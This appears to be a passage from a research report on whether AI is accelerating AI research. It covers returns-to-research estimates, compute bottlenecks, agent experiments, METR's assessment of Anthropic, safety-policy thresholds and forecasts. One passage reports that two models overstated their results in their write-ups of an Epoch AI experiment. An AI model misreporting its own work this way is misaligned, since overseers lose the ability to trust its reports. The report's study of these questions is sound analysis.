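Researchers can estimate r by dividing the past growth rate of efficiency by that of research effort. Tadepalli combines four estimates of algorithmic progress into a rate of about 2.5-fold a year, and finds that staff at leading AI companies grew about 2.4-fold a year. The natural logarithms of these rates are 0.92 and 0.86, so r is 0.92 ÷ 0.86 = 1.07.

Other estimates come from Ho and Whitfill, Davidson and Houlden, and Epoch AI, which also studied older kinds of software.

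| Field | Central estimate of r | Range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Mostly language models, measured against company staff | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Tadepalli |
| Image recognition, 2012–2022, measured against the number of published researchers | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 | Epoch AI |
| Image recognition | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Image recognition | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | Davidson and Houlden |
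| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Epoch AI |
| Learning by trial and error from less data | 1.6 | – | Epoch AI |
| Linear programming, a method of optimisation | 1.1 | – | Epoch AI |
| Programs that solve logic puzzles | 3.5 | – | Epoch AI |
| Algorithms in general, measured against programmers and computer science degrees | About 4 | – | Eth and Davidson |

Eth and Davidson's best guess is that r is between 1 and 4 for AI software as a whole. They raise the historical estimates because companies also improve models after the main training, and because measures of efficiency do not capture new abilities. They think each of these factors might double r. It is reasonable to adjust upward for both, but the size of the adjustments is a guess.

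Most of the central estimates are above 1, but nearly all the ranges include 1. The highest estimates are for programs that solve logic puzzles, which have little in common with language models, so these estimates are among the least relevant. Most of the estimates also count only people as research input, although companies were giving those people far more compute every year. If the compute produced some of the progress, more researchers alone would have produced less, and r for AI researchers on fixed compute would be lower than these figures.

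Cunningham and colleagues count compute as well as people as research input. They assume that research input and efficiency have both tripled each year, which puts r at 1. But they cite estimates of yearly progress that range from 1.5-fold for small models to 10-fold for everything a company does to improve its models. If research input still tripled each year, those estimates would put r between 0.4 and 2.1. The threshold lies in the middle of this plausible range, so past progress doesn't clearly show whether r is above or below it.

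All of this concerns AI that does the whole job. For AI that only helps people, Cunningham and colleagues calculate how much each new model would have to speed up research for progress to sustain its own acceleration. Each one-point gain on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines scores from many tests, would have to make research 15 percent more productive. Anthropic engineers' own estimates of how much Claude helps them imply about 9 percent per point, and are probably too high. But the effect of each point has been growing, so Cunningham and colleagues do not rule out that it will pass 15 percent soon.

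Better data might not end the disagreement. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop of AI company staff, officials and academics. The participants could not agree whether automated research was more likely to speed up or level off. They also disagreed about how AI research works, so each side could fit new data into its own view.

### The compute limit

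AI researchers need chips for their experiments as well as for their own thinking. If they come up with a thousand ideas a day and the company can test ten, a thousand more ideas may add little. Economists often describe such a case with a function that has a constant elasticity of substitution. With equal weights on compute for experiments, K, and research labour, L, it is

R = [½ K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)).

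The elasticity σ (sigma) measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is 0.5, the formula simplifies to

R = 2 ÷ (1/K + 1/L).

Suppose K and L both start at 1, so research input R is also 1. Ten times as much labour raises R to 1.82, a hundred times as much raises it to 1.98, and no amount of AI labour can raise it above 2. With λ at 0.6, doubling R makes progress 52 percent faster. Once A has grown 2.3-fold, the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas has cancelled that gain, and from then on progress is slower than it was before AI took over.

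The limit is very sensitive to σ. Unlimited labour can raise research input at most 5-fold if σ is 0.7, but 512-fold if it is 0.9. If σ is 1 or more, there is no limit. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, describes σ = 1 as the simplest case. That case is close to what the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, assumes for labour and compute. If σ is 1 and the two have equal weights, a hundred times as much labour gives ten times as much research input. That halves r, from 1.2 to 0.6 in the example, so progress slows. Abundant labour can make up for fixed compute well enough to leave r at 1.2 only if σ is above 1.

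### Attempts to measure the elasticity

Epoch AI has argued that AI research could well run into this limit, because such limits are common elsewhere. It cites an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing, in a passage quoted in Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, apply the same figure to the whole economy. Better teaching materials help a school, for example, but pupils still need a classroom and a teacher, so the gains from better materials level off. Factories and schools may be poor guides to AI research, though, because someone who understands an experiment well can often replace it with a much smaller one, whereas a car maker can save little or no steel by thinking harder about each car.

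Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ in AI research. They collected 27 annual observations, each for one company, covering OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over this period. If companies responded by using far more compute per employee, the two inputs are easy to substitute for each other and σ is high.

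On this measure σ was 2.58, well above 1. But the newest models grew enormously, and an experiment that was useful in 2016 might be too small to be useful in 2024. Whitfill and Wu therefore also measured compute by the number of experiments it could run at nearly the size of the newest models. The cost of such an experiment rose faster than wages. On this measure σ was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

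The two results differ on whether experiments must grow with the newest models. If experiments can stay small, cheaper chips and better algorithms keep raising the number a company can run each year. If experiments must grow, a company with a fixed stock of chips can never run more of them. The transformer is some evidence that small experiments can be enough. Gundlach and colleagues found that its advantage grew with scale, but the advantage was already large in small models, so a small experiment would have shown less of it and still led researchers to choose the transformer. Other ideas may work only at large scale, and a company that tested them only in small experiments would reject them.

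The data cannot settle this. Nobody outside the companies knows how much compute went to research each year, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always one third of the compute used for training. The exact fraction does not matter if it stayed the same, but if it changed, both estimates could be wrong. Whitfill and Wu also had to guess many of the salaries, and their staff counts include people who do no research.

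Work in 2026 has not produced a better figure. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the 2025 findings inconclusive. They suggest that companies randomly give some teams more staff and others more compute, or at least ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice as much of each. Tadepalli borrows an elasticity of 0.61 (range 0 to 0.83) from a model of the wider economy and repurposes it to represent how well progress on some research tasks can make up for slow progress on others. Compute for experiments does not appear in that model.

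### Keeping pace with rivals

Competition erodes AI income, so an owner who wants to live on it needs only an AI that improves as fast as rivals' AI does, without relying on scarce human researchers. Such an AI would be a self-renewing endowment even if progress did not accelerate. Cunningham and colleagues similarly distinguish AI that can match human researchers' improvements at the same cost from AI that keeps speeding up its own progress.

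Suppose two companies have equal compute and AI that does all their research, with r at 0.7. Progress slows for both, but neither falls behind or needs to hire anyone, and customers have no reason to switch. Both companies have a self-renewing endowment, in the sense that AI maintains their position, even though neither has self-accelerating progress.

An owner who starts slightly behind is safer if progress slows than if it speeds up. Suppose one company starts twice as efficient as the other, which puts it six months ahead in the examples above. If r is 0.7, the follower stays six months behind, but six months brings less progress each year. By the time the leader is 1,024 times as efficient as the follower was at the start, its lead has shrunk from 2-fold to 1.3-fold. If r is 1.2, its lead has grown to 3.5-fold by that point and keeps growing. Self-acceleration could therefore ruin every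 owner except the leader.

A compute limit would stop progress from accelerating, but would not necessarily make people more valuable. Suppose, in the example with σ at 0.5, that a company has a hundred times its original research labour, nearly all of it AI. Doubling that labour again raises research input by only 0.5 percent, so a rival that hired thousands of ordinary researchers would gain almost nothing. If the rival doubled its compute instead, its research input would nearly double, and the owner would have to match the rival's chips rather than its staff to keep up.

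People would keep their value if they could do something that AI could not. If a few of them chose experiments so well that each unit of compute became 20 percent more productive, research input would rise by almost 20 percent. A company without such people would fall behind one that had them, and its AI would not be a self-renewing endowment. Showing that companies will continue to depend on people therefore requires evidence that human judgement will stay better than AI's, not just evidence that compute is scarce.

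Keeping pace with rivals does not guarantee a profit. If five companies' AI systems all improve at the same speed, competition could still keep each company from earning much rent. A company would also need loyal customers, cheap electricity or more chips than the others to earn the kind of income that oil provides.

### A few people who remain essential

AI may take over most research tasks long before it takes over all of them. In Tadepalli's model, the tasks depend on one another, so the ones that only people can do hold back the rest. If AI does a share α (alpha) of the tasks and has unlimited compute, a staff of L people can achieve at most

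research capacity = L ÷ (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ)).

With σ at 0.5 and AI doing 90 percent of the tasks, L people could do L ÷ 0.1² research, or 100 times what they could do without AI. Ten people could then do as much research as 1,000 could without AI. Research would stop if all ten left, so each would have enormous leverage over the company. But a ruler could cheaply satisfy so few people, or replace them with people from abroad.

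Progress could accelerate in this model even if AI never does every task, but only if AI both becomes cheaper to run and takes over the remaining human tasks fast enough. Tadepalli estimates the returns at 3.45 for taking over tasks, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22, and 1.07 for efficiency. Both were above 1 in 49 percent of 200,000 simulations that drew the uncertain numbers at random, though Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability. In this model, an owner could have explosive progress and still depend on a handful of people, the reverse of the two companies whose AI keeps pace while progress slows.

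The high figure for tasks depends on measuring difficulty by how long a task takes a person. On this assumption, AI that can handle tasks twice as long takes over about 60 percent of the work that only people could do before. But a senior researcher may need only five minutes to decide which of two large experiments to run, and that decision could be harder for AI than a week of programming. If so, people could keep doing the last remaining tasks for much longer than the length of those tasks suggests.

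### Time, data, judgement and chips

Some experiments take weeks no matter how many AI researchers there are. Ord uses "generation time" for the time from one AI system to the better one it helps to build. If every generation takes at least three months, A can't become infinite in a finite time, however large each improvement is. Growth could still be faster than exponential, and companies might shorten the generation time. Davidson gives the example of a company whose software has become 10,000 times better. If it trained its next model for one month instead of three, it would keep a 3,333-fold gain and have the model two months sooner. Slow experiments delay a company's rivals as much as the company itself, so they are a much better argument against an explosion than against a self-renewing endowment.

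Access to data could give some AI owners an advantage over others. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), a policy paper, lists data and compute among the things that may slow software progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument that most algorithmic progress has really been progress in data, such as filtering out bad text or paying for better examples. If the best new data comes from doctors, lawyers and engineers at work, an AI owner would depend on many people besides its researchers. They would be harder to confine to an enclave, although the owner might buy the data from abroad or have AI write the examples.

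AI could also improve quickly at research and slowly at the work customers pay for. An AI researcher can test within hours whether a program runs faster, but may need months to find out whether a model gives good business advice. Cunningham and colleagues think that an acceleration limited to easily checked tasks is more likely in the near future than a general one. Some of those gains would soon run out. Software that already uses half of a chip's capacity, for example, cannot become more than twice as fast. An owner in this position would still need people who understood what customers wanted and whose judgement no automatic test could replace. None of the growth models describes this judgement well. Tadepalli also leaves out the opposite possibility, that AI becomes much better than any person at choosing what to study.

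The models hold compute fixed to isolate the effect of software. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was growing about 2.5-fold a year. If research compute grew at that rate and nothing else limited research, steady progress would be possible even with r at 0.7. In the example with λ at 0.35, efficiency growth would settle at about 8.5-fold a year. An owner that could not buy more chips would then fall steadily behind those that could, however good its AI researchers were.

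Making and running chips takes money, factories, electricity and land. Revenue from better AI can pay for more chips, which helps the companies that are already ahead. But most AI owners do not make their own chips, so a foreign government or supplier could cut off their supply. Local residents can also get in the way, and Cunningham and colleagues note that their opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Residents can do this without any skill in AI research, as long as their government lets them object.

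## Measurements of how much AI research AI can do

The growth models mostly assume AI that can do everything an AI researcher does. Researchers can test how close today's systems come by giving an AI agent a research problem to work on alone and grading the result. They can also look inside a company that uses AI heavily and measure whether its models are improving faster. In 2026, agents working alone mostly failed at original research, but an outside evaluator concluded that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, probably in large part because of AI.

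### Agents working alone

In October 2026 Epoch AI published *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, which tested whether two models could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently devised. Neither model had seen the human method, and each ran experiments costing thousands of dollars. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are poor evidence that they could invent such a method.

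The first two models also overstated their results in their write-ups. An owner who left research to such a system would need someone to check its reports, or at least an automatic test whose result did not depend on the system's own account of its work.

Matching the human method is a demanding standard, because Epoch AI compared the models with an idea that had worked, and most people's ideas for improving training methods come to little. A company can also afford many failures. Suppose an attempt costs $5,000 and one in 200 produces a method as good as the human one. Each success would then cost $1 million on average, which is trivial for a company that spends billions on research compute, and the company could identify the successes by testing them. But this works only if the attempts differ enough that they don't all fail for the same reason, such as a model's tendency to try small variations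 on known methods.

There is some evidence of that habit. In March 2026 the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy left an AI agent running for about two days to improve the training of a small language model. It tried some 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, which together cut training time by 11 percent. Karpathy had missed these improvements when working by hand, but did not consider them groundbreaking. In a public contest to train a similar model as fast as possible, a training method called Muon, invented by humans, cut the time by 21 percent. Developers later used it for some very large models. By spring 2026, the contest entries made with AI's help had saved about 1 percent each.

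Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents a less well-defined task. They took two unpublished papers submitted to the NeurIPS conference and gave agents the central question of each, along with six days and thousands of dollars of compute. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on either question. The researchers who had written the original papers graded the agents' papers and clearly rejected both.

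The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not have learned the answers in training. The graders had spent months on the questions and knew the subject better than ordinary reviewers would, but this may also have made them hard to please. The experiment covered only two papers, and another human team might not have answered such a question in six days either. It does show clearly which part of the job the agents could do.

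The researchers Owen (2024) interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* had expected this division. They thought AI would take over engineering sooner than coming up with ideas. They also thought that AI able to pass the engineering tests of the time would speed up research considerably, so they expected companies to feel an effect before the whole job was automated.

Agents can choose their own research questions, but so far the questions have not been very good. The system described in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) wrote five papers with no research input from people beyond one or two sentences setting the research area. Its choice of question depended heavily on those sentences. AI reviewers judged the papers acceptable or borderline for a workshop, where standards are lower than at a main conference, and rated their novelty low. Nobody compared these ratings with human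 decisions.

Most tests of AI research use problems whose answers a computer can check. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a post about the Kirgis experiment, notes that agents have made progress on many such problems over the past year, which led some people to think that fully automated research was near. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update on public models, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. METR is best known for its "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that a model completes half the time. Measuring a horizon of several weeks requires tasks that take people weeks, and people willing to do them for comparison.

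The failures of 2026 may therefore soon be out of date. OpenAI and Anthropic have already replaced the two models that scored 15 and 2 percent. An owner deciding whether to keep a research staff would care more about how well the next few models perform than about those scores, and would probably see them months before the public did.

### Code and staff opinion at Anthropic

Researchers at AI companies work alongside their agents. A researcher can choose the question, have AI write the code, discard a bad result and try again the same afternoon. In June 2026 Tom's Hardware reported that, according to Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that the company merged into its software. On the hardest and vaguest coding tasks, Claude succeeded 76 percent of the time in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic also asks each new model to make a piece of training code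 run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. The size of these gains depends on how slow the original code was, so they do not mean that Anthropic could train its next model at 1/52 of the cost.

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each merged about eight times as much code a day as in 2021 to 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. In a staff note for METR, Thomas Kwa calculated what the figure would imply if the new code were as good and as concise as the old. In every model Kwa tried, coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's effective output, though some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

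Staff opinions vary widely with the wording of the question. When METR (2026) surveyed users of AI tools, the median respondent reported working about 3 times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. The gap makes sense if AI helps most with work that people would otherwise have skipped. Respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and expected it to be 2.5 times as valuable by March 2027.

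Such answers are weak evidence of a company's progress. In a May 2026 review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) criticised the company for relying on a small staff survey with coarse answer options, and for counting a missing answer as a "no". METR also said the report had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it. That possibility soon became the main subject of METR's work at Anthropic.

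Outside experts had doubted the larger productivity claims. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by Ryan Greenblatt, proposes a strict test of a fourfold gain. The company would have to be as well off with its AI as it would be without AI but with every technical employee working four times as fast, including in meetings. Greenblatt thought a gain of that size very unlikely. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

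### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR staff examined Anthropic's research from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their findings on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the arrangements. A team equivalent to two and a half full-time people held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free for the work. One team member received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during this period, and a colleague without that conflict checked the member's work.

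The main measure was Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025.

| Analysis | Rate since October 2025, compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 times (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
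| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

Anthropic progressed at 1.9 times its earlier rate, making nearly as much progress in one year as it previously would have in two. The 95 percent interval makes this figure look more certain than it is. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Much of the wider range of estimates comes from different assumptions about how hard the tests are, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. METR suggested that the lower figure of 1.4 may have arisen because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less closely tuned to the tests than its competitors' are.

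A single jump could also have produced a high average across a run of public models. Suppose the index used to rise by 10 points a year and then rose by 19. If one unusually good model had contributed the extra 9 points, the index would go back to rising by 10, for a total gain of 29 points after two years. If the yearly rate had nearly doubled, the total gain would be 38. Mowshowitz thinks the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos, but that the unreleased ones rule it out. Brinsa gives a more careful account of METR's position, in which the unreleased models made a lasting change more plausible, but an unusually slow period before late 2025 could have exaggerated it.

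The tests mostly have clear answers, and METR limited its conclusion to "well-specified tasks". Epoch AI also found that AI progress has sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. Customers also buy legal and business advice, and nobody knows whether Anthropic is improving that advice twice as fast.

METR relied on records and interviews and did not ask to test the unreleased models itself. It still had far better access than any earlier outside evaluator is known to have had, and its staff found more acceleration than they had expected. The doubling is a good central estimate, but the evidence is also consistent with a much smaller change.

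### Separating AI from compute and staff

A company can speed up its research by buying chips or hiring people as well as by using AI. METR judged that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026. If the rate of progress rose from 1 to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase, and the rate without it would have been about 1.2.

METR reached the 80 percent figure partly by elimination. Its data on training runs made it confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Hiring was harder to rule out. One researcher at Anthropic told METR that hiring was probably the largest factor, but the staff as a whole did not agree on this. METR thought that causes other than AI were important in late 2025 but had become less so since. The figure is a judgement with no published calculation behind it. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the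 assessment, notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic redacted the reasons.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that METR ruled out only the compute for training and not the compute for experiments. If AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas worth testing, so the company has a reason to give them more chips. Tadepalli uses a model of Greenblatt's in which

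software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

If AI multiplies research labour by K and the company also multiplies research compute by K, labour accounts for 55 percent of the combined effect and compute for 45 percent. Splitting METR's 80 percent in the same ratio attributes 44 percent of the acceleration to AI and 36 percent to compute, leaving 20 percent for everything else.

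The calculation assumes that each extra unit of compute costs the same. But chips are scarce, and a company that moves them into research has fewer left to serve customers. If the cost rises steeply, the company buys less compute and AI's share of the credit is larger. Tadepalli calculates that the cost would have to rise about 2.5-fold with every doubling of research compute for AI's share to reach 80 percent, and doubts that it rises that fast. Some of METR's interviews support the view that compute mattered. One researcher said that staff were "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code".

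The dispute matters for anyone who wants to slow AI by limiting research compute, but it matters less for whether an owner depends on people. On Tadepalli's account, Anthropic added the compute because AI had made it more useful, and neither chips nor AI bargain for political rights. Either way, additional staff account for at most part of the remaining 20 percent. But this doesn't measure how much the company would lose if its existing staff left.

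### How much faster the researchers became

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff voted with emoji on how much the best internal model sped up their own work. The average in October was about 12 times. METR treated this as very loose evidence, but Cotra argues that a doubling of overall progress implies a similar speedup.

Cotra argues that AI improves through better algorithms and more training compute. Suppose each used to contribute 1 unit of progress a year, for a total of 2. If the total doubles to 4 while compute still contributes 1, algorithms must contribute 3, so algorithmic progress has tripled. If algorithms instead contributed 2 of an original 3 units, they would have to contribute 5 of the 6 units after the doubling, which is 2.5 times as much. Cotra allows for a range of 2 to 3 times because METR's estimate is uncertain and AI did not cause all of the change.

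Algorithmic progress requires both research labour and compute to test ideas. If the two matter equally and compute is unchanged, progress rises with the square root of labour. To make progress 2 to 3 times as fast, AI would have to multiply research labour by 4 to 9. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the multiple has to keep growing to maintain the pace. Cotra roughly estimates that this multiple has now reached 10.

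If the elasticity is 0.5, as in the earlier example, extra labour can at most double research input, so AI labour alone could not have tripled algorithmic progress. Either the elasticity is higher, or Anthropic also gave its researchers much more compute, as Tadepalli believes. If they did get more compute, a gain much smaller than tenfold would be enough to explain METR's result, and the agreement with the emoji poll would be a coincidence.

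### What Anthropic kept from the public

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report. METR states that the redactions covered "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", including estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said this information could help other developers move faster, a reason METR did not endorse. METR disclosed which of its conclusions depended on redacted evidence, but acknowledged that readers have to rely on its judgement more than they should.

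*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. A serious enough shortage of good research ideas that only people could supply would be such a bottleneck. METR either saw no such shortage or expected AI or the existing staff to cope with it. Outsiders can't tell which, so details about bottlenecks would be especially useful for judging how much AI research depends on people.

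Anthropic's reason for the redactions also suggests that its methods are not widely known, since otherwise it would lose little by describing them. To catch up, a country without access to those methods would have to find them itself or hire people who knew them, so experienced researchers have some value even where AI does most of the programming.

### The threshold for research acceleration

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules on precautions for more capable models, includes a formal threshold for this kind of progress. According to Cotra's summary of the version in force since July 2026, the threshold is reached only if Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research. The increase must also be plausibly due to AI automating research, and not to more compute or other inputs.

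Under the wording "observe or expect", Anthropic can declare the threshold met if measurements show that progress has already doubled, or if it predicts that progress will double with models still in development. In the second case, no finished model needs to have met the threshold.

In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and thought this more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

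On 2 November, in the amended prospectus, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Four days later Cotra argued from METR's assessment that Anthropic already had. On 10 November Anthropic determined that it had met the threshold, based on models it expected to have. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, a technical report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic stated that this model alone did not meet the threshold. The two statements are consistent because the determination relied on expected progress, which the threshold allows, while the system card assessed an existing model.

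METR's doubling would not necessarily satisfy the policy either. METR compared recent progress with the average rate from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy compares it with the fastest sustained rate from before AI was much help. If the policy's baseline was 20 percent higher than METR's, progress at 1.9 times METR's baseline would be only about 1.6 times the policy's. How much of the speedup is due to AI is just as uncertain. On Tadepalli's figures, AI's direct contribution would make progress only 1.44 times as fast.

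Crossing this threshold does not mean that Anthropic could dismiss its researchers, since AI could accelerate research long before it could automate it. According to the forecasting firm FutureSearch, the model card for Google's Gemini 4 Argon sets separate thresholds for automating AI research and for accelerating it, and the model had reached neither.

### Faster researchers and replaced researchers

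The tests of lone agents are compatible with the measurements at Anthropic. An agent that writes and debugs code, runs experiments and reports the results can save a researcher days on every idea. One of METR's interviewees said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now try far more of them. An agent can speed up the company this way without coming up with good ideas itself, as long as people supply them and recognise which results deserve more compute.

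Suppose two companies each have 1,000 researchers and, with AI, do as much research as 10,000 people could without it. In the first, AI makes each researcher ten times as productive. In the second, AI does the work of 9,000 people on its own, and the 1,000 researchers are as productive as they were before. If labour and compute matter equally, both companies progress at the same speed, and an evaluator who measured only their models would find no difference between them.

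If half of each company's researchers left, the first company would lose half of its research capacity and progress 29 percent more slowly, while the second would lose 5 percent of its capacity and progress about 2.5 percent more slowly. Researchers could bargain hard only in the first company. METR's doubling is therefore consistent with both a company that depends heavily on its researchers and one that barely needs them.

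A more direct finding in METR's assessment suggests that Anthropic resembles the first company. METR concluded that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people. This agrees with the experiments by Epoch AI and by Kirgis and colleagues, and it comes from inside a company with stronger models than those experiments could use. It is the best available evidence that Anthropic still depended on human researchers in October 2026. But staff also described "signs of life", early indications that such contributions might come soon.

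AI that speeds up research can make researchers more valuable for a time. If each one does the work of ten, a rival that hires ten researchers gains as much as it once did from hiring a hundred. An owner could not safely cut a staff of 1,000 to 100 while rivals with equally good AI and equal compute kept theirs, because the company would have a tenth of its rivals' research labour and, on the same assumptions, progress about a third as fast. An owner with no strong rivals could make the cut and still progress as fast as before AI.

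The gains would not go to everyone in the research workforce. Many of the roughly 10,000 people who do frontier research spend much of their time on programming and infrastructure, the work that agents completed without help in the Kirgis experiment. If companies come to need only the people who choose questions and judge results, those people may earn more while the total number of researchers falls. Epoch AI has begun to break the work down further in a list of more than sixty research tasks, each rated from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it. Repeating these ratings every few months could show which jobs are disappearing, though the ratings depend on the raters' opinions. A single task rated 0 could also keep a company dependent on people if research cannot go on without that task.

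A better test would be to let agents run an important project for several months while a human team with the same compute ran a similar one. Companies may already do something like this privately. If so, an owner and a government with access to the results could learn that AI had replaced most researchers well before researchers elsewhere did. People who overestimated their bargaining power as a result might put off asking for lasting guarantees until it was too late to get them.

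## Forecasts and scenarios for AI income after research is automated

Researchers who want lasting guarantees from an employer or a government have to win them before AI can do their work. Forecasts of when that could happen differ by decades. The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which revised the group's forecasts on 10 November. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of a large standing panel, conducted between 20 April and 11 May. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) reports a small pilot survey by METR and the same institute. Both surveys questioned AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions on many subjects.

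| Who answered | When | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel | April–May 2026 | AI on sale beats 90 percent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 80% before 2100; if it happens, median year 2050 (experts) or 2047 (superforecasters) |
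| METR pilot, 8 experts and 10 superforecasters | 2025 | AI makes six years' worth of earlier progress within two years, before 2029 | 20% (experts), 8% (superforecasters) |

### Why the dates differ

The panel's median of 2050 implies about a 40 percent chance by 2050, not even odds, because it assumes the event happens before 2100, which the median expert thought 80 percent likely. On the same assumption, experts put a quarter of the probability before 2039 and three quarters before 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 gives overall chances of about 20 percent by 2039 and 60 percent by 2065.

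Much of the gap between 2027 and 2050 comes from differences in the questions. The AI Futures Project asked about research inside one company. The panel's definition requires a product that anyone can buy for no more than five times the cost of human labour. More than half of the panel must also agree that the product exists. An AI company could replace its researchers in 2027 and still need many more years to build a system that does the work of good lawyers, accountants and editors.

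Wording can't explain the whole gap between the forecasts. Lifland and colleagues also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028, while the panel's answers imply about a 20 percent chance that AI will meet a standard that is in some ways easier by 2039. The two groups seem to disagree about how quickly automated research would lead to AI that can do everything else.

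They also had different evidence. The panel answered six months before METR published its estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. Lifland and colleagues name that estimate as the biggest reason for their change, and they calculate from it that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even under their most aggressive model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4 percent.

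They then tried several ways of extending the recent trend:

- Continuing the recent improvement in "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments, gives July or September 2027.
- Continuing the speed-up that staff report in their own work gives mid-2028.
- Continuing the rise in the share of tasks that Anthropic has automated gives late 2027.
- Running their own model and keeping only the cases that match METR's estimate gives February 2027, or later if the cases must also match a slower speed-up in May.

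These dates agree more closely than independent forecasts would, because much of the evidence behind them comes from one company. If Tadepalli is right that extra compute explains part of what METR attributed to AI, the calculations that use METR's figure start from too high a value. Lifland and colleagues could not confidently explain why their earlier model had been so wrong.

The group has predicted both too much progress and too little. In 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had reached about 65 percent of the predicted pace, and later revised the figure to about 75 percent. By November the group thought the acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario. Its members want companies to pause, which gives them a reason to stress early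 dates, but they will soon be embarrassed if a forecast for 2027 is wrong.

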